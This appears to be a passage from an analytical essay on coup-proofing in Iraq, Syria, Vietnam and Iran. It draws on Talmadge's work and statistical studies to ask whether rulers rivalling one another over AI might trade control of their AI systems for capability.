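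By then the quality of commanders had fallen as well. Qusay, who supervised the Guard, had almost no military experience. A senior Iraqi leader quoted in the NZ Herald said that Saddam picked "uneducated, untalented" people who posed no threat to him. James Lacey, a researcher who later studied the regime, told a Council on Foreign Relations event that his team had expected to find Saddam's best commander in charge of the Special Republican Guard, but learned that the man in the post had a reputation as "pretty much a buffoon".

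The money also did not reach the men who were supposed to fight. The RAND study reports that four days before the war, Saddam's aides gave about 150 generals 1 million dinars each. A Republican Guard colonel told The Independent that ordinary soldiers earned 20,000 dinars a month, so each gift was worth more than four years of a soldier's pay. The coalition captured only about 7,000 of some 350,000 Iraqi troops, and most of the rest went home.

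It's hard to say how much coup-proofing contributed to this defeat. Hosmer also lists Saddam's strategic misjudgements, poor morale and the coalition's far superior forces, and thinks any one of the main weaknesses might have been enough to prevent an effective defence. Woods doubts that a better plan, based on fighting in the cities, would have changed the outcome, though he thinks it would have killed considerably more coalition soldiers.

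Woods's testimony also casts doubt on the claim that rulers knowingly give up strength for loyalty. Saddam believed that a coup was his greatest danger and that the Americans wouldn't dare to march on Baghdad. He judged armies by their willingness to take casualties, and it never occurred to him that poor training would be dangerous against a foreign enemy. On this account, he didn't think he was giving up much. In the 1980s, however, fear of losing to Iran led him to expand the Republican Guard and recruit for competence, so he could apparently recognise the danger of a weak army once an enemy had made it obvious. A ruler might similarly accept weaker AI because nobody had told him how far behind it was, which wouldn't show a considered preference for control.

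### Syria in 2024

Syria's army collapsed even faster, and against a much weaker opponent. Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked in late November 2024, took Aleppo within two days and reached Damascus in less than two weeks. Bashar al-Asad, who had succeeded his father Hafez in 2000, fled to Moscow.

Some of the causes go back to Hafez's methods. In *An Army of “Sons of the Regions”*, Khaddour (2026) describes a system in which an army division was mainly a means of controlling a province, and its commander could profit from its olive groves, canteens and fuel. This arrangement gave commanders a good reason not to rebel, and Khaddour thinks it protected the regime from coups. Once civil war broke out in 2011, it became a burden, and the regime turned increasingly to local militias. But in *Strength in Weakness*, Khaddour (2016) argued that decades of corruption also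 helped the army hold together through tens of thousands of defections.

By 2024 the Syrian army was badly weakened. Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* (2024) draws on a dozen sources, including deserters and senior officers. One conscript, who was paid about $40 a month, described an outpost that should have had nine soldiers but had three, partly because others had bribed their way out of serving. Iranian officers and their allies from militias such as Lebanon's Hezbollah had been running much of the army's command structure, but most of them had left by the time the rebels attacked. Thirteen years of war, sanctions and inflation had also done great damage, so coup-proofing explains only part of the collapse.

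It is harder to explain why the best-trained and most loyal units didn't fight for Damascus. Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, suggests that Bashar had broken an implicit bargain with the Alawites, who had lost tens of thousands of men defending him and whose incomes had then fallen sharply. The generals may also have concluded that he could no longer get help from abroad. Sayigh wrote within days of the regime's collapse and presents parts of this as conjecture. If he's right, the ruler had to keep rewarding loyalty that was based on religion and privilege. Paine's model predicts that soldiers who would lose their position with the ruler will fight for him. Many Alawites did so for years, but by the end their position was hardly worth defending.

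Neither Saddam nor Bashar fell to a coup, so in that narrow sense coup-proofing worked to the end in both countries. Sayigh thinks Syrian commanders may well have told Bashar they wouldn't fight for him, but that they lacked the independence to take power themselves, as Egypt's generals did in 2011. Quinlivan had written that the danger to a regime comes from its regular army's active opposition, not its passivity, but in 2003 and 2024 passivity was enough to let an attacker in.

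Syria's reliance on foreign officers may be the part of this history most relevant to AI, though this too is an inference. A ruler who keeps his own AI systems weak so that he can control them might compensate by renting stronger ones from a foreign company or an allied state. He would then depend on a supplier that could withdraw when he most needed help, as the Iranians and Hezbollah did.

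## Talmadge's paired comparisons of armies at war

Quinlivan's three regimes were all Arab autocracies, and the armies of Iraq and Syria had their worst defeats against the United States and Israel, which were richer and democratic. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge pointed out that we can't tell from those cases how much of the weakness came from coup-proofing and how much from poverty, culture or autocracy itself. As a fairer test, she compared the armies on both sides of two wars between autocracies, North against South Vietnam and Iran against Iraq, in her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011). She later published a book on the subject, *The Dictator's Army* (2015).

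In one of her cases, during a war that was going badly, Saddam Hussein relaxed his control over part of his army to make it fight better. If rivalry would push rulers to accept less control over AI in return for more capability, we should expect to find this sort of behaviour in the history of armies.

### Four practices and three tasks

Talmadge thinks the way politicians interfere with their armies matters more than the amount of interference, which political scientists had long argued about. Adolf Hitler and David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, both kept close personal control of their officers, and their armies fought well. Argentina's army faced no civilian interference because it answered to a junta of its own generals, but many of its conscripts crumbled in the Falklands in 1982.

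She looks at what leaders do in four areas, each of which they can arrange for fighting power or for protection against coups.

| Practice | Arranged for fighting power | Arranged for protection from coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Leaders promote officers who do well in battle or training and dismiss those who fail | Leaders promote loyalists and remove officers able enough to be dangerous |
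| Training | Units train often and realistically, in large formations as well as small ones | Leaders restrict exercises, especially large ones, which could disguise a coup |
| Command | Officers in the field make decisions within a single chain of command | Leaders make even minor decisions themselves and divide other powers among rival commanders |
| Information | Units talk to one another and report bad news | Leaders keep officers apart and spy on them |

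Talmadge calls the middle column "best practices" and the right-hand column "worst practices". These names are a little misleading, because she grades the practices only by how they affect a conventional war against another state. She accepts that the worst practices may protect a ruler very well at home. Many leaders adopt a mixture, and some adopt the worst practices for reasons unrelated to coups, such as needing the army to run the provinces.

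She judges battlefield effectiveness by whether an army can do three increasingly difficult things. The first is cohesion, meaning that its soldiers stand and fight. The second is basic tactics, such as handling weapons properly and using the ground for cover. The third is complex operations, in which infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft work together and junior officers improvise within a common plan. An "excellent" army can do all three, while an "adequate" one can't do complex operations. A "mediocre" army holds together, often because its officers will shoot anyone who runs, but has little skill, and a "poor" one falls apart.

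The army that fights better does not always win the war. Germany fought well in both world wars and lost, while the Soviet Union beat Finland in the winter of 1939–40 despite fighting badly.

### The trouble with counting casualties

Counting how many enemy soldiers an army kills for each one it loses is a simpler way to measure its performance, but it gives strange results. Talmadge tried it for 35 pairs of opponents in conventional wars between 1945 and 1991. South Korea's near-collapse in 1950 ranked as the third-best performance of the period, and South Vietnam came out ahead of North Vietnam in 1975, the year the North overran it. The measure can reward bad armies because soldiers who run away early don't die in large numbers, while good soldiers who refuse to retreat may.

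She then adjusted the counts for each country's population, industry and other resources. This put Iraq at the top of the list for its performance against the United States in 1991, presumably because the United States had such an advantage in resources that the formula predicted an even more lopsided defeat. Dividing deaths by the number of troops each side sent to the war gave sensible results for the Gulf War and the Falklands, but again showed South Korea beating the North.

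Talmadge read accounts of individual battles, many of them in military archives, and asked the same questions about each one. This avoids the problem of the soldiers who run away, but it makes the results depend on her judgement. She graded the leaders' practices as well as the fighting, and she knew how both wars had ended. As a partial safeguard, she set out beforehand which findings would count against her theory, then looked for battles that seemed to contradict it.

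Her choice of wars also limits what we can conclude. She dropped pairs such as Israel and its Arab neighbours, where wealth or democracy could easily explain the result, and then very short wars and poorly documented ones. Of the nine pairs left, she chose two that were long, well documented and puzzling. They are good cases for testing whether coup-proofing can make similar armies fight differently, but they don't show how often it does. Talmadge and the political scientist Vipin Narang later studied that question with a dataset of many wars.

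### South Vietnam's army and the fear of coups

An international conference divided Vietnam in 1954, after France's defeat. Both halves were poor, rural and autocratic, with populations of about the same size. The South received enormous American aid, and its people arguably had more to lose, since the North wanted to take over their country and transform it. Under most theories of military power, the two armies should have been about equally good.

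South Vietnam's leaders had good reason to fear their officers. Within months of the country's division, the army's chief of staff boasted that he needed only to pick up the telephone to start a coup against Ngo Dinh Diem, who became the country's first president. Paratroopers and marines tried to overthrow Diem in 1960, two of his own pilots bombed his palace in 1962, and a group of officers overthrew and killed him in November 1963. Seven more changes of government followed in about two years, five of them coups. General Nguyen Van Thieu, one of the officers behind the 1963 coup, eventually became president and kept most of Diem's methods.

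Diem reviewed senior promotions himself. South Vietnamese used to say that an officer had to be loyal to Diem, share his Catholic faith, belong to his party and come from his family's region. The head of the American advisory mission complained in 1957 that the government transferred efficient officers. Under American pressure, Thieu introduced promotion for performance in battle, but it accounted for fewer than 2 percent of promotions in 1968. In 1967, American advisers called the commanders of three divisions "flatly incompetent". The ruling generals agreed, but left them in place because Thieu's regime needed their political support. When two of them lost their commands in 1969, the army put them in charge of training.

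Training was poor, although the Americans had paid for plenty of it. The country had 33 training centres by 1970, up from one in 1956, but in the first half of 1969 two-thirds of the army's manoeuvre battalions did no training at all, and only 4 percent did a month or more. Coup-proofing only partly explains this. Officers also governed most of the provinces, and commanders didn't want to release men they needed for local security and administration.

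The poor training of the elite units is harder to understand, because Diem and Thieu kept paratroopers, marines, rangers and armour partly as a counterweight to the regular army. Diem created his Rangers by taking one company from each infantry battalion and renaming it. His armoured crews appeared in parades but rarely practised with infantry. Unlike the parallel forces that Quinlivan studied, these units were no better trained than the regular army, so Diem seems to have given up fighting power without gaining much protection. Talmadge takes this as a sign that leaders' decisions about their armies can be quite irrational.

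Diem sometimes bypassed the general staff by radioing orders directly to regiments from a van in the palace garden. He and Thieu moved commanders often so that none could build up a following, and they gave elite forces and provincial troops separate chains of command. Diem's brother ran a secret party with cells throughout the army, and some generals were so worried about informers that they hesitated to plan operations with their own staff. Thieu discouraged his generals from meeting because he thought a conversation about the war would turn to politics. The informers weren't very useful for learning about the enemy, since they tended to tell Diem what he wanted to hear. In 1959 and 1960 he still believed he was beating the communist guerrillas, who were in fact growing stronger.

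### Ap Bac and Binh Gia

We can see how these arrangements worked in a single day's fighting at Ap Bac, in the Mekong Delta. On 2 January 1963, about 1,200 South Vietnamese troops attacked roughly 350 lightly armed guerrillas. The attackers had helicopters, artillery and 13 armoured personnel carriers, and planned to close in from three sides.

Colonel Bui Dinh Dam commanded the attack, but Major Lam Quang Tho controlled two of its three prongs. Tho was also the province chief and took his orders through a different ministry. Diem had arranged this so that no divisional commander would have armour to use in a coup. Dam outranked Tho and ordered Tho's local troops forward three times, but Tho ignored him. One of Tho's own officers asked at least three times for permission to attack, and Tho refused each time, apparently because he needed those men to govern his province. The captain commanding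 the armoured carriers had a reputation for aggression, but he moved very slowly because he was waiting for Tho's approval.

By late afternoon, the only way to trap the guerrillas was to drop paratroopers on the open eastern side. Diem had told Dam's superior, General Huynh Van Cao, to keep casualties low, and Cao had the paratroopers dropped to the west instead. Diem thought casualties in failed offensives had provoked the 1960 coup attempt, but Talmadge says he was wrong. The paratroopers landed just before dusk, many of them in front of the guerrillas' guns. During the night, the guerrillas slipped away to the east.

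The South Vietnamese also had bad luck. Fog delayed the landings, an American adviser picked a landing site close to hidden guns, and the captain of the armoured company was knocked out for 20 minutes. Some problems came from a lack of skill. One crew had mixed the fuel for its flamethrower so badly that an adviser compared the result to a cigarette lighter. But Tho could ignore Dam because Diem had designed the system that way, not because of bad luck or a lack of skill. On most days, that design probably did make a coup harder.

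Ap Bac also shows why Talmadge distrusts casualty counts. By the usual estimates, the guerrillas lost about 100 dead and the South Vietnamese 63, and an American headquarters report concluded that the guerrillas had been defeated.

Two years later, at the hamlet of Binh Gia, the communists fielded a much larger force, about the size of a division. The South Vietnamese sent in Ranger battalions one after another, and the enemy destroyed or badly damaged three of them. The corps commander didn't ask for the paratroopers in the national reserve because he was convinced he wouldn't get them. General Nguyen Khanh, who was running the country, was busy with a rival in Saigon and seems hardly to have noticed the battle until its fourth week. By the time three battalions of paratroopers arrived, the enemy had gone.

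A marine battalion at Binh Gia doesn't fit Talmadge's theory. It fought hard and well in an ambush, and two of its companies got back to the hamlet in good order, although Saigon had treated the marines much as it treated its other elite forces. She says the reason isn't clear. Bad practices evidently made good fighting less likely but not impossible.

### An exception in the north of the country

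The most striking exception was the 1st Division, which guarded the area bordering North Vietnam. From 1966, Thieu chose its commanders for their record in battle, beginning with Colonel Ngo Quang Truong, and Truong chose his battalion commanders the same way. The division's rapid-reaction company, the Hac Bao or "Black Panthers", trained regularly and realistically.

The division's most severe test came in early 1968, when North Vietnamese forces seized much of Hue, the old imperial capital, during the Tet offensive. The division had to retake the Citadel, the walled city at Hue's centre, from a larger force. American units also fought in Hue, but in a separate sector. Talmadge rates both the division and its opponents there as cohesive, tactically skilled and capable of complex operations. She found the division's performance over the major battles of the war "virtually indistinguishable"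 from that of North Vietnamese units.

This comparison within one army is more convincing than the one between the two countries. The 1st Division had the same government, culture and American backing as the divisions that did badly, so none of these can explain why it did better. It is still only one division, and its success may have owed a lot to Truong, whom both South Vietnamese and Americans considered an outstanding officer. Even so, coup-proofing would still help explain why the other divisions did badly, because South Vietnam presumably had other capable officers and its promotion system was designed to pass them over.

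Talmadge leaves partly open why Thieu didn't run the whole army like this, but her sources suggest some answers. A former South Vietnamese general said after the war that Thieu didn't want good men in leading positions because they might mount a coup. According to the US Army's history of the period, promoting officers quickly on merit would also have broken up the personal ties that kept the senior generals in power. So even if Thieu had trusted his best officers, promoting them would have brought him into conflict with the other generals.

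It may also have mattered that Hue is several hundred kilometres from Saigon, so an able commander there was badly placed to seize the presidential palace. This is an inference, and there is some evidence against it. Many of the division's soldiers had sided with a Buddhist uprising in 1966 that nearly brought the government down, so if Thieu had cared only about loyalty, he would have kept talented commanders away from this division. But Truong had helped to put the uprising down, which made him a proven loyalist as well as a good general. Thieu may not have had many others who were both.

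### Control in North Vietnam

North Vietnam's leaders wanted control over their army at least as much as Diem did. They described the Communist Party's authority over it as "absolute, direct, and complete", and put political officers in almost every unit. Talmadge finds that they nevertheless followed best practices almost throughout.

Officers generally had to be party members, but membership was common, and they also had to show that they could fight. Recruits did about three months of initial training, including only about two weeks on politics. After a battle, soldiers and officers met to criticise their own performance and could bring up mistakes without punishment. In 1952 the party gave political officers the power to countersign orders, which caused a good deal of friction, and a few commanders reportedly shot their political officers. As the war with the South grew, military commanders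 took over combat decisions, while political officers monitored them, reported to the party and looked after morale.

Some of this comes from North Vietnam's official history, and the government had good reason to flatter its army. However, prisoners and defectors gave similar accounts of the training and of who made decisions in battle.

North Vietnam's army was both tightly controlled and very good, so its leaders seem to have hardly faced a trade-off between loyalty and competence. They had little reason to fear a coup, because they had built the army from scratch and the same dozen or so men ran both the army and the party. Vo Nguyen Giap, the army's best-known general, held six military and political posts at once. Diem, by contrast, had taken over officers who had served the French, and some of them were plotting against him. The comparison shows how much the fear of a coup can weaken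 an army, but not that Diem could have survived if he had copied the North.

None of Talmadge's work concerns AI, but the change in the political officers' role may be relevant to it. An officer who must approve every order slows an army down, whereas one who watches and reports may barely reduce its effectiveness. Similarly, a ruler who monitored his AI systems closely might lose less capability than one who insisted on approving everything they did. But North Vietnam could rely on light supervision because its commanders were already loyal, which weakens the comparison. A ruler who doubted his AI's loyalty might not think monitoring was enough.

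### Iraq loosens its grip on the Republican Guard

Iran and Iraq were less evenly matched than the two Vietnams. Iran was richer and had three times as many people, while Iraq had more and better weapons and stronger allies. Both governments kept their armies under tight political control.

Saddam had never served in the army and was a general only because Iraq's military academy had given him an honorary degree. When he invaded Iran in 1980, he ran his whole army by what Talmadge classes as worst practices. By her definitions, this means he promoted officers for loyalty and distrusted the capable ones, restricted training, made decisions himself, and discouraged officers from sharing information or reporting failure. Iraq couldn't win the war even though it had better weapons than Iran.

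Iran wasted its advantages too. In the first battles, its best troops were regular units that had trained with the Americans under the Shah, who was overthrown in the 1979 revolution. Iran's new leaders wrongly gave the credit to their revolutionary volunteers and pushed the regulars aside. After that, both armies were about equally bad, and neither could break the deadlock from roughly 1982 to 1986.

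In February 1986, Iranian forces crossed the Shatt al-Arab waterway and captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Persian Gulf. Talmadge writes that by then the harm done by Saddam's old methods had been obvious for several years, "even to him". That year he adopted something close to best practices in all four areas, but only for the Republican Guard, while the regular army stayed under the old rules. Guard officers could now rise through competence, their units trained seriously and in large formations, commanders had more freedom to make decisions in battle, and information moved more easily between units and up to Baghdad. The Guard also grew from about one brigade in 1980 to 28 by 1988.

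In April 1988, Iraqi forces led by the Guard retook Faw in less than two days. They won again near Basra in May and in the Majnoon marshes in June, and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in July. In Talmadge's account, the Guard now fought much better than before, and better than both the Iranians and the rest of Iraq's army.

The units Saddam improved belonged to his own guard force, which he had most reason to trust, and the army as a whole gained little independence. Thieu had similarly given the 1st Division to a man who had already proved his loyalty. Each allowed competence where he thought it was least likely to threaten him, and left most of his army as it was.

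The change also did not last. The Guard's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 surprised Iraq's own chief of staff, which suggests that information was flowing no more freely at the top than before. In the war that followed, some Iraqi units surrendered as soon as they met the enemy, while others stood and fought. Once Iran was no longer a danger, Saddam apparently went back to worrying mainly about his officers. The ban on rigorous training that Woods described dates from these later years.

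### What this suggests about rivalry over AI

The Iraqi case is good evidence that an autocrat who values control can give some of it up when he fears losing a war. If rulers treat AI the same way, they might loosen their controls under pressure from a rival, though probably only for a few systems run by people they trust. Their other systems might remain less capable and more restricted.

The delay matters at least as much. Saddam needed years of failure before he changed anything, and he survived them because Iran's army was in no better shape than his. A ruler who fell behind in AI might not have that long, and he might not notice he was behind, because a gap between AI systems may be much less obvious than an enemy army on his territory. He could keep choosing control until it was too late to catch up. But he might be able to lift some restrictions on an AI system in an afternoon, whereas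 changing an army means retraining thousands of people.

### Other explanations for the victories of 1988

Other advantages besides better practices helped Iraq win. By 1988, Iran was running short of weapons, money and volunteers. Iraq used chemical weapons heavily in its final offensives, and the United States gave it intelligence about Iranian positions. Iraq also had far more men and guns at the points it attacked. A less competent Guard with all these advantages would quite possibly have won too, only more slowly and with more casualties.

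Part of this objection can be answered, because Iraq had better weapons and stronger allies for most of the war and gained little from them. Foreign intelligence and poison gas could also help the regular army, so they don't easily explain why the Guard did better than other Iraqi units. But besides adopting new practices, the Guard had better equipment and higher pay, and could pick its recruits, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Saddam's decision to loosen control. Talmadge's evidence makes it likely that the change helped, but doesn't show how much.

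### Whether we can know what rulers feared

To show that Saddam changed the Guard because he had come to fear defeat more than a coup, we need evidence of his fears besides the change itself. Without it, the argument is circular. We would infer that any ruler who strengthens his army feared his foreign enemies and that any ruler who weakens it feared his officers, so no behaviour could prove the theory wrong.

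To avoid this, we need evidence of what a ruler feared that doesn't come from how he treated his army. We have some for Iraq. The timing fits, since Saddam acted in the year Iran took Faw, and Talmadge could use records and audio tapes that American forces had captured from his regime. Diem's enemies had attacked him so often that the reason for his worry is clear. Most autocrats leave a much thinner record, and for a living ruler deciding about AI, we may have almost no evidence except what he does.

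Talmadge's view of what explains leaders' choices seems to have shifted. In the thesis, she calls these choices "highly contingent" and says nobody can reliably predict them from the dangers a country faces. In her book and a later article, *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016), she explains the four practices by the mix of internal and external threats to a regime. She calls the article's evidence a "plausibility probe", a first check on whether a theory deserves a full test.

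The thesis gives good reason for caution about the newer view. Joseph Stalin purged his officer corps to protect himself from a coup in the late 1930s, when the Soviet Union had few allies and faced serious threats from both Germany and Japan. If rulers reliably gave up control when foreign dangers grew, he would have promoted his best officers instead. Talmadge reports that decades of research have found no credible evidence that his officers were planning a coup.

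## Statistical studies of coup-proofing and performance in war

The two wars Talmadge studied are too few to show how often coup-proofing weakens an army, so other political scientists have looked for a pattern across many countries and wars. They have to reduce each army to a few numbers, which loses most of the detail about what a ruler did and why but lets them check whether Iraq and South Vietnam were typical.

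### How researchers measure coup-proofing

Most of this work covers only counterbalancing, because it's easier to count a country's armed forces than to find out how a ruler picks his colonels. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, used a measure that several later studies have borrowed. They list every organisation that could fight on the ground, including paramilitary ones, and work out what share of the total personnel (s) each has. The effective number of forces is then

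1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A country whose soldiers all belong to one army scores 1, and a country with two equal forces scores 2. If the army has 80 percent of the soldiers and a palace guard the other 20 percent, the score is 1 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5. *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* (Powell 2017) reports scores from 1 to 5.6 for the authoritarian regimes it covers, with a median of 1.6.

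The formula uses only the number of troops in each force, so a guard with tanks beside the palace counts the same as an equal number of riflemen in a distant province. It also leaves out promotion, training and surveillance, so a ruler who kept a single army and promoted only his relatives would score 1.

### Deaths in battle

Pilster and Böhmelt judged armies by the loss-exchange ratio, the number of attackers killed for each defender killed. A lower ratio is better for the attacker. At Ap Bac, for example, 63 of the attacking South Vietnamese and about 100 guerrillas died, so the ratio was about 0.63.

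Pilster and Böhmelt compared attackers and defenders in interstate wars between 1967 and 1999. Sudduth reports that the more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more of its soldiers died for each of the defender's soldiers killed. Pilster and Böhmelt had expected this because they think coup-proofing harms officers' leadership, soldiers' initiative and coordination between units.

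They argue that performance in war depends on the difference in coup-proofing between the two sides. Two heavily coup-proofed armies could therefore be evenly matched, as Iran's and Iraq's were for much of the 1980s. It is an inference that the same would be true of AI, but if it were, a ruler could safely give up a good deal of capability for control as long as every rival did too.

The ratio's main weakness is that it can make an army that fights badly look effective, which is why Talmadge rejected casualty counts. The casualty figures are also unreliable, because Pilster and Böhmelt took them from a single historical encyclopedia and governments at war often lie about their dead.

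### Victory and defeat

Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, looked at a wider range of things that rulers do to their armies, and at who won the wars they fought. Earlier researchers had often treated a recent coup as the sign of bad relations between a government and its army. By that standard, the United States and Iraq looked the same when they fought in 1991, because neither had had a recent coup. But Americans don't expect their officers to seize power, whereas Saddam had purged anyone who might have managed it.

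Narang and Talmadge asked 13 questions about the history of each country at war. *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the study, says they covered the interstate conflicts of the last century and lists some of the questions. These include whether the country has ever had a military coup, whether its leader is a former officer, whether the army has repressed dissent in the last five years, whether an intelligence service watches the army, and whether civilian leaders and officers have a regular forum for exchanging information.

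Narang and Talmadge found that armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit, such as ethnicity or ideology, were about three times as likely to lose as armies that didn't. Armies that played a large part in running their own country also lost nearly three times as often as those that didn't. After accounting for regime type and material strength, they still found that coup-proofing and a large internal role were associated with a substantially lower chance of winning.

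The exact multiples may be unreliable. According to Chicago Policy Review, every army that discriminated in this way lost within six months, and a result with no exceptions probably comes from a small number of wars. Hindsight may also have biased the results, because historians tend to write more about the failings of armies that lost.

Two of the practices they examined, ideological training and having paramilitary forces, had no significant effect on who won. The result for ideological training fits Talmadge's finding that North Vietnam's army taught politics and fought well. The result for paramilitary forces appears to conflict with Pilster and Böhmelt's work, because their measure of coup-proofing depends heavily on such forces. The two studies could still both be right, since a divided army may lose more men than it should and still win through numbers or allies, and a modest effect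 is hard to detect in a small set of wars.

If Narang and Talmadge are right, rulers lose more by choosing commanders for loyalty than by keeping a second force to watch the first. Their study isn't about AI, but it raises the question of whether a ruler might likewise lose less by running several capable AI systems that check one another than by settling for a weaker one because he thinks it is more obedient.

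Averages for a whole country can also hide where the damage occurs. Government troops tend to fight less effectively further from the capital, and *Capital gains* (2026) examines how counterbalancing changes this pattern. The effect could go either way. Quinlivan's rulers kept their best units near the capital, which should make the decline with distance steeper. But a ruler may also feel safer giving an able commander a remote post, as Thieu did with the 1st Division, which would make the decline gentler.

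### Whether counterbalancing prevents coups

These studies measure only how much coup-proofing harms performance in war, but a ruler also needs to know whether it prevents coups. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined statistics on security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies. She found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with other security forces, but no less common. Creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

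She attributes the failures to resistance from some soldiers. Members of a presidential guard can expect a new military government to demote or disband them, so they have a reason to fight it. This seemed to matter more in her cases than the difficulty of coordinating a plot across several forces. The reasoning resembles Paine's argument about cronies who fight because they would fall with the ruler. It may not apply to AI systems that monitor one another, since they have no jobs to lose unless their designers give them some equivalent.

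Whether a new force helps the ruler on balance depends on the size of the two effects. Suppose he faces a 10 percent chance of a coup attempt in the next year and half of attempts succeed, so his chance of being overthrown is 5 percent. If the new force raises the chance of an attempt to 15 percent but cuts the success rate to 30 percent, his risk falls to 4.5 percent. If the success rate falls only to 40 percent, his risk rises to 6 percent.

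The kind of force seems to matter. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's later book, new popular militias and intelligence services were associated with more coup attempts in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police showed no significant link. De Bruin accepts that she can't rule out that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup, in which case the new forces would be a result of the danger rather than its cause.

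Other studies disagree with her about which part of the problem counterbalancing solves. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, found that coup attempts become rarer as a ruler divides his forces, up to about two equally strong organisations, and more common beyond that. Sudduth describes a 2012 study by Powell in which the result depended on how he measured counterbalancing.

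| Study | Effect on coup attempts | Effect on whether attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Powell, using the effective number of forces | None | None |
| Powell, using the size of paramilitary forces relative to the army | Fewer attempts | Less success |
| Böhmelt and Pilster, 1975–99 | Fewer up to about two equal forces, then more | No clear effect |
| De Bruin | No fewer, and more in the year after a new force | Less success |

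The different measures probably explain some of this. De Bruin explains in *6+1 Questions* (2021) that she used more than 2,200 documents and other sources on 110 countries over fifty years, and checked which forces could actually stop a coup. Jerg Gutmann wishes she had compared her new measure with the old ones. He says his own research on coups left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent them.

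*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, by the political scientist Holger Albrecht, casts even more doubt on coup-proofing. Albrecht counted coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. They became rarer, but a ruler's risk of falling to one at some point during his time in office stayed the same, even in coup-proofed regimes. Both can be true if rulers last longer. If half of all rulers eventually fall to a coup, a country will have far fewer coups when each ruler stays for twenty years instead of five.

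Albrecht found that plotters tend to attempt coups just after a change of ruler or when a ruler has stayed so long that his rule seems to be ending. On this account, coup-proofing mostly delays coups. That may be all a ruler wants, since a man of 60 who expects to govern until he dies would give up a lot for twenty more years in power.

### The price in rebellion

Rulers who protect themselves from coups may also raise the risk of civil war. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, found that African countries with more counterweights to the army were significantly more likely to have civil conflict. He thinks leaders who fear a coup trade one risk for the other. This can make sense for the leader, even if it doesn't for the country, because coups remove more leaders than rebellions do. In the dataset used in Powell's 2017 article, more than 500 leaders lost power by irregular means,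 and coups removed over five times as many of them as rebellions did.

In that article, Powell studied 107 authoritarian countries between 1971 and 2011 to see when the exchange goes badly. He counted a new conflict when fighting killed at least 25 people in a year, and left out events that were really coups. For an otherwise typical country with an effective number of 3, the predicted chance of a new conflict in any year was 1.5 percent with no risk of a coup, 2.7 percent with a 10 percent chance of a coup attempt, and 5.8 percent with a 20 percent chance.

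Those figures keep the number of forces fixed and vary only the coup risk, but one can also use his coefficients to estimate the effect of adding forces at a given coup risk. In his basic model, each additional effective force multiplied the odds of a new conflict by about 1.6 when the coup risk was 10 percent and by about 3.5 when it was 20 percent. With no coup risk, an additional force made no clear difference.

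Powell's explanation is that coup-proofed rulers often have a capable force but are afraid to send it away. His main example is Iraq in 2014. The prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, had put a special operations force under his direct control and worked to expand it from about 4,500 men to 10,000. In June, as many as 30,000 regular soldiers fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters. In August, amid rumours of a coup, Maliki deployed elite troops around Baghdad. Saddam Hussein had sent his Republican Guard to the front against Iran in the 1980s, but Iran could have overthrown him, whereas the Islamic State probably couldn't have taken Baghdad. Maliki had come to power through elections, so he is an imperfect guide to how autocrats behave.

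Powell's statistical evidence is a little weaker than it looks. He used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction and so are easier to pass. With the more common two-tailed test, his result would meet the usual 5 percent threshold for significance in only one of his three methods, though the effect is in the same direction in all three. He also had to estimate the risk of a coup from factors such as wealth, economic growth and military spending, because nobody can observe it directly.

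### How rulers respond to foreign threats

If foreign rivalry makes rulers less willing to accept a weaker army in exchange for control, countries in more danger from abroad should have less divided armies. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster's *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects* takes account of countries' past wars in a study of 145 states between 1976 and 2005. Each past war was associated with a fall of about 0.04 in a country's effective number of forces, which is small and too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. This isn't strong evidence that rulers ignore foreign threats, because a state that fought its wars decades ago could have the same number of past wars as one that expects an invasion next month.

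Rulers may also leave their armies divided because they have found other ways to defend themselves. Sudduth describes research by Brown, Fariss and McMahon, who found in worldwide data from 1970 to 2001 that leaders who had weakened their armies by coup-proofing tended to compensate by developing weapons of mass destruction and forming alliances. Such weapons and alliances can make up for a weak army, at least against an invader, without giving any general more power at home.

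This finding is one of the most relevant in the literature to rivalry over AI, because it suggests that a ruler under pressure from a rival might keep his controls and look for strength elsewhere, such as in nuclear weapons or an ally's technology. But a ruler can also loosen his controls while seeking such substitutes. In the war with Iran, Saddam used chemical weapons and also gave the Republican Guard more freedom to fight. The pattern also doesn't prove that coup-proofing came first, since a ruler with a strong foreign protector may divide his army because he can rely on that protector for defence. Secret weapons programmes are also hard to count.

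These rulers may also fear military defeat less than one would expect. Sudduth reports studies suggesting that losing a war doesn't necessarily hurt leaders of coup-proofed regimes, since their officers can't punish them for it. Coup-proofing might therefore reduce a ruler's risk of losing office after a defeat, and with it his reason to repair his army, though it wouldn't protect him from an enemy who marched on the capital.

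War may also make a ruler's own officers less dangerous. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, modelled the time until a coup. They found that the risk of a coup falls during prolonged wars between states, and they found no sign that war raises it. They argue that a long war closes off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups. This broadly fits McMahon and Slantchev's prediction that a serious enemy needn't make the army less loyal, although the reason is different.

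If so, a long rivalry could weaken the case for control by making capability more valuable and disloyalty less likely. But secure governments may be more willing to start wars or better able to keep fighting them, which would produce the same correlation. There are also exceptions, such as South Vietnam's wartime coups. And an AI rivalry without fighting might not keep potential plotters busy, because it wouldn't send them to the front.

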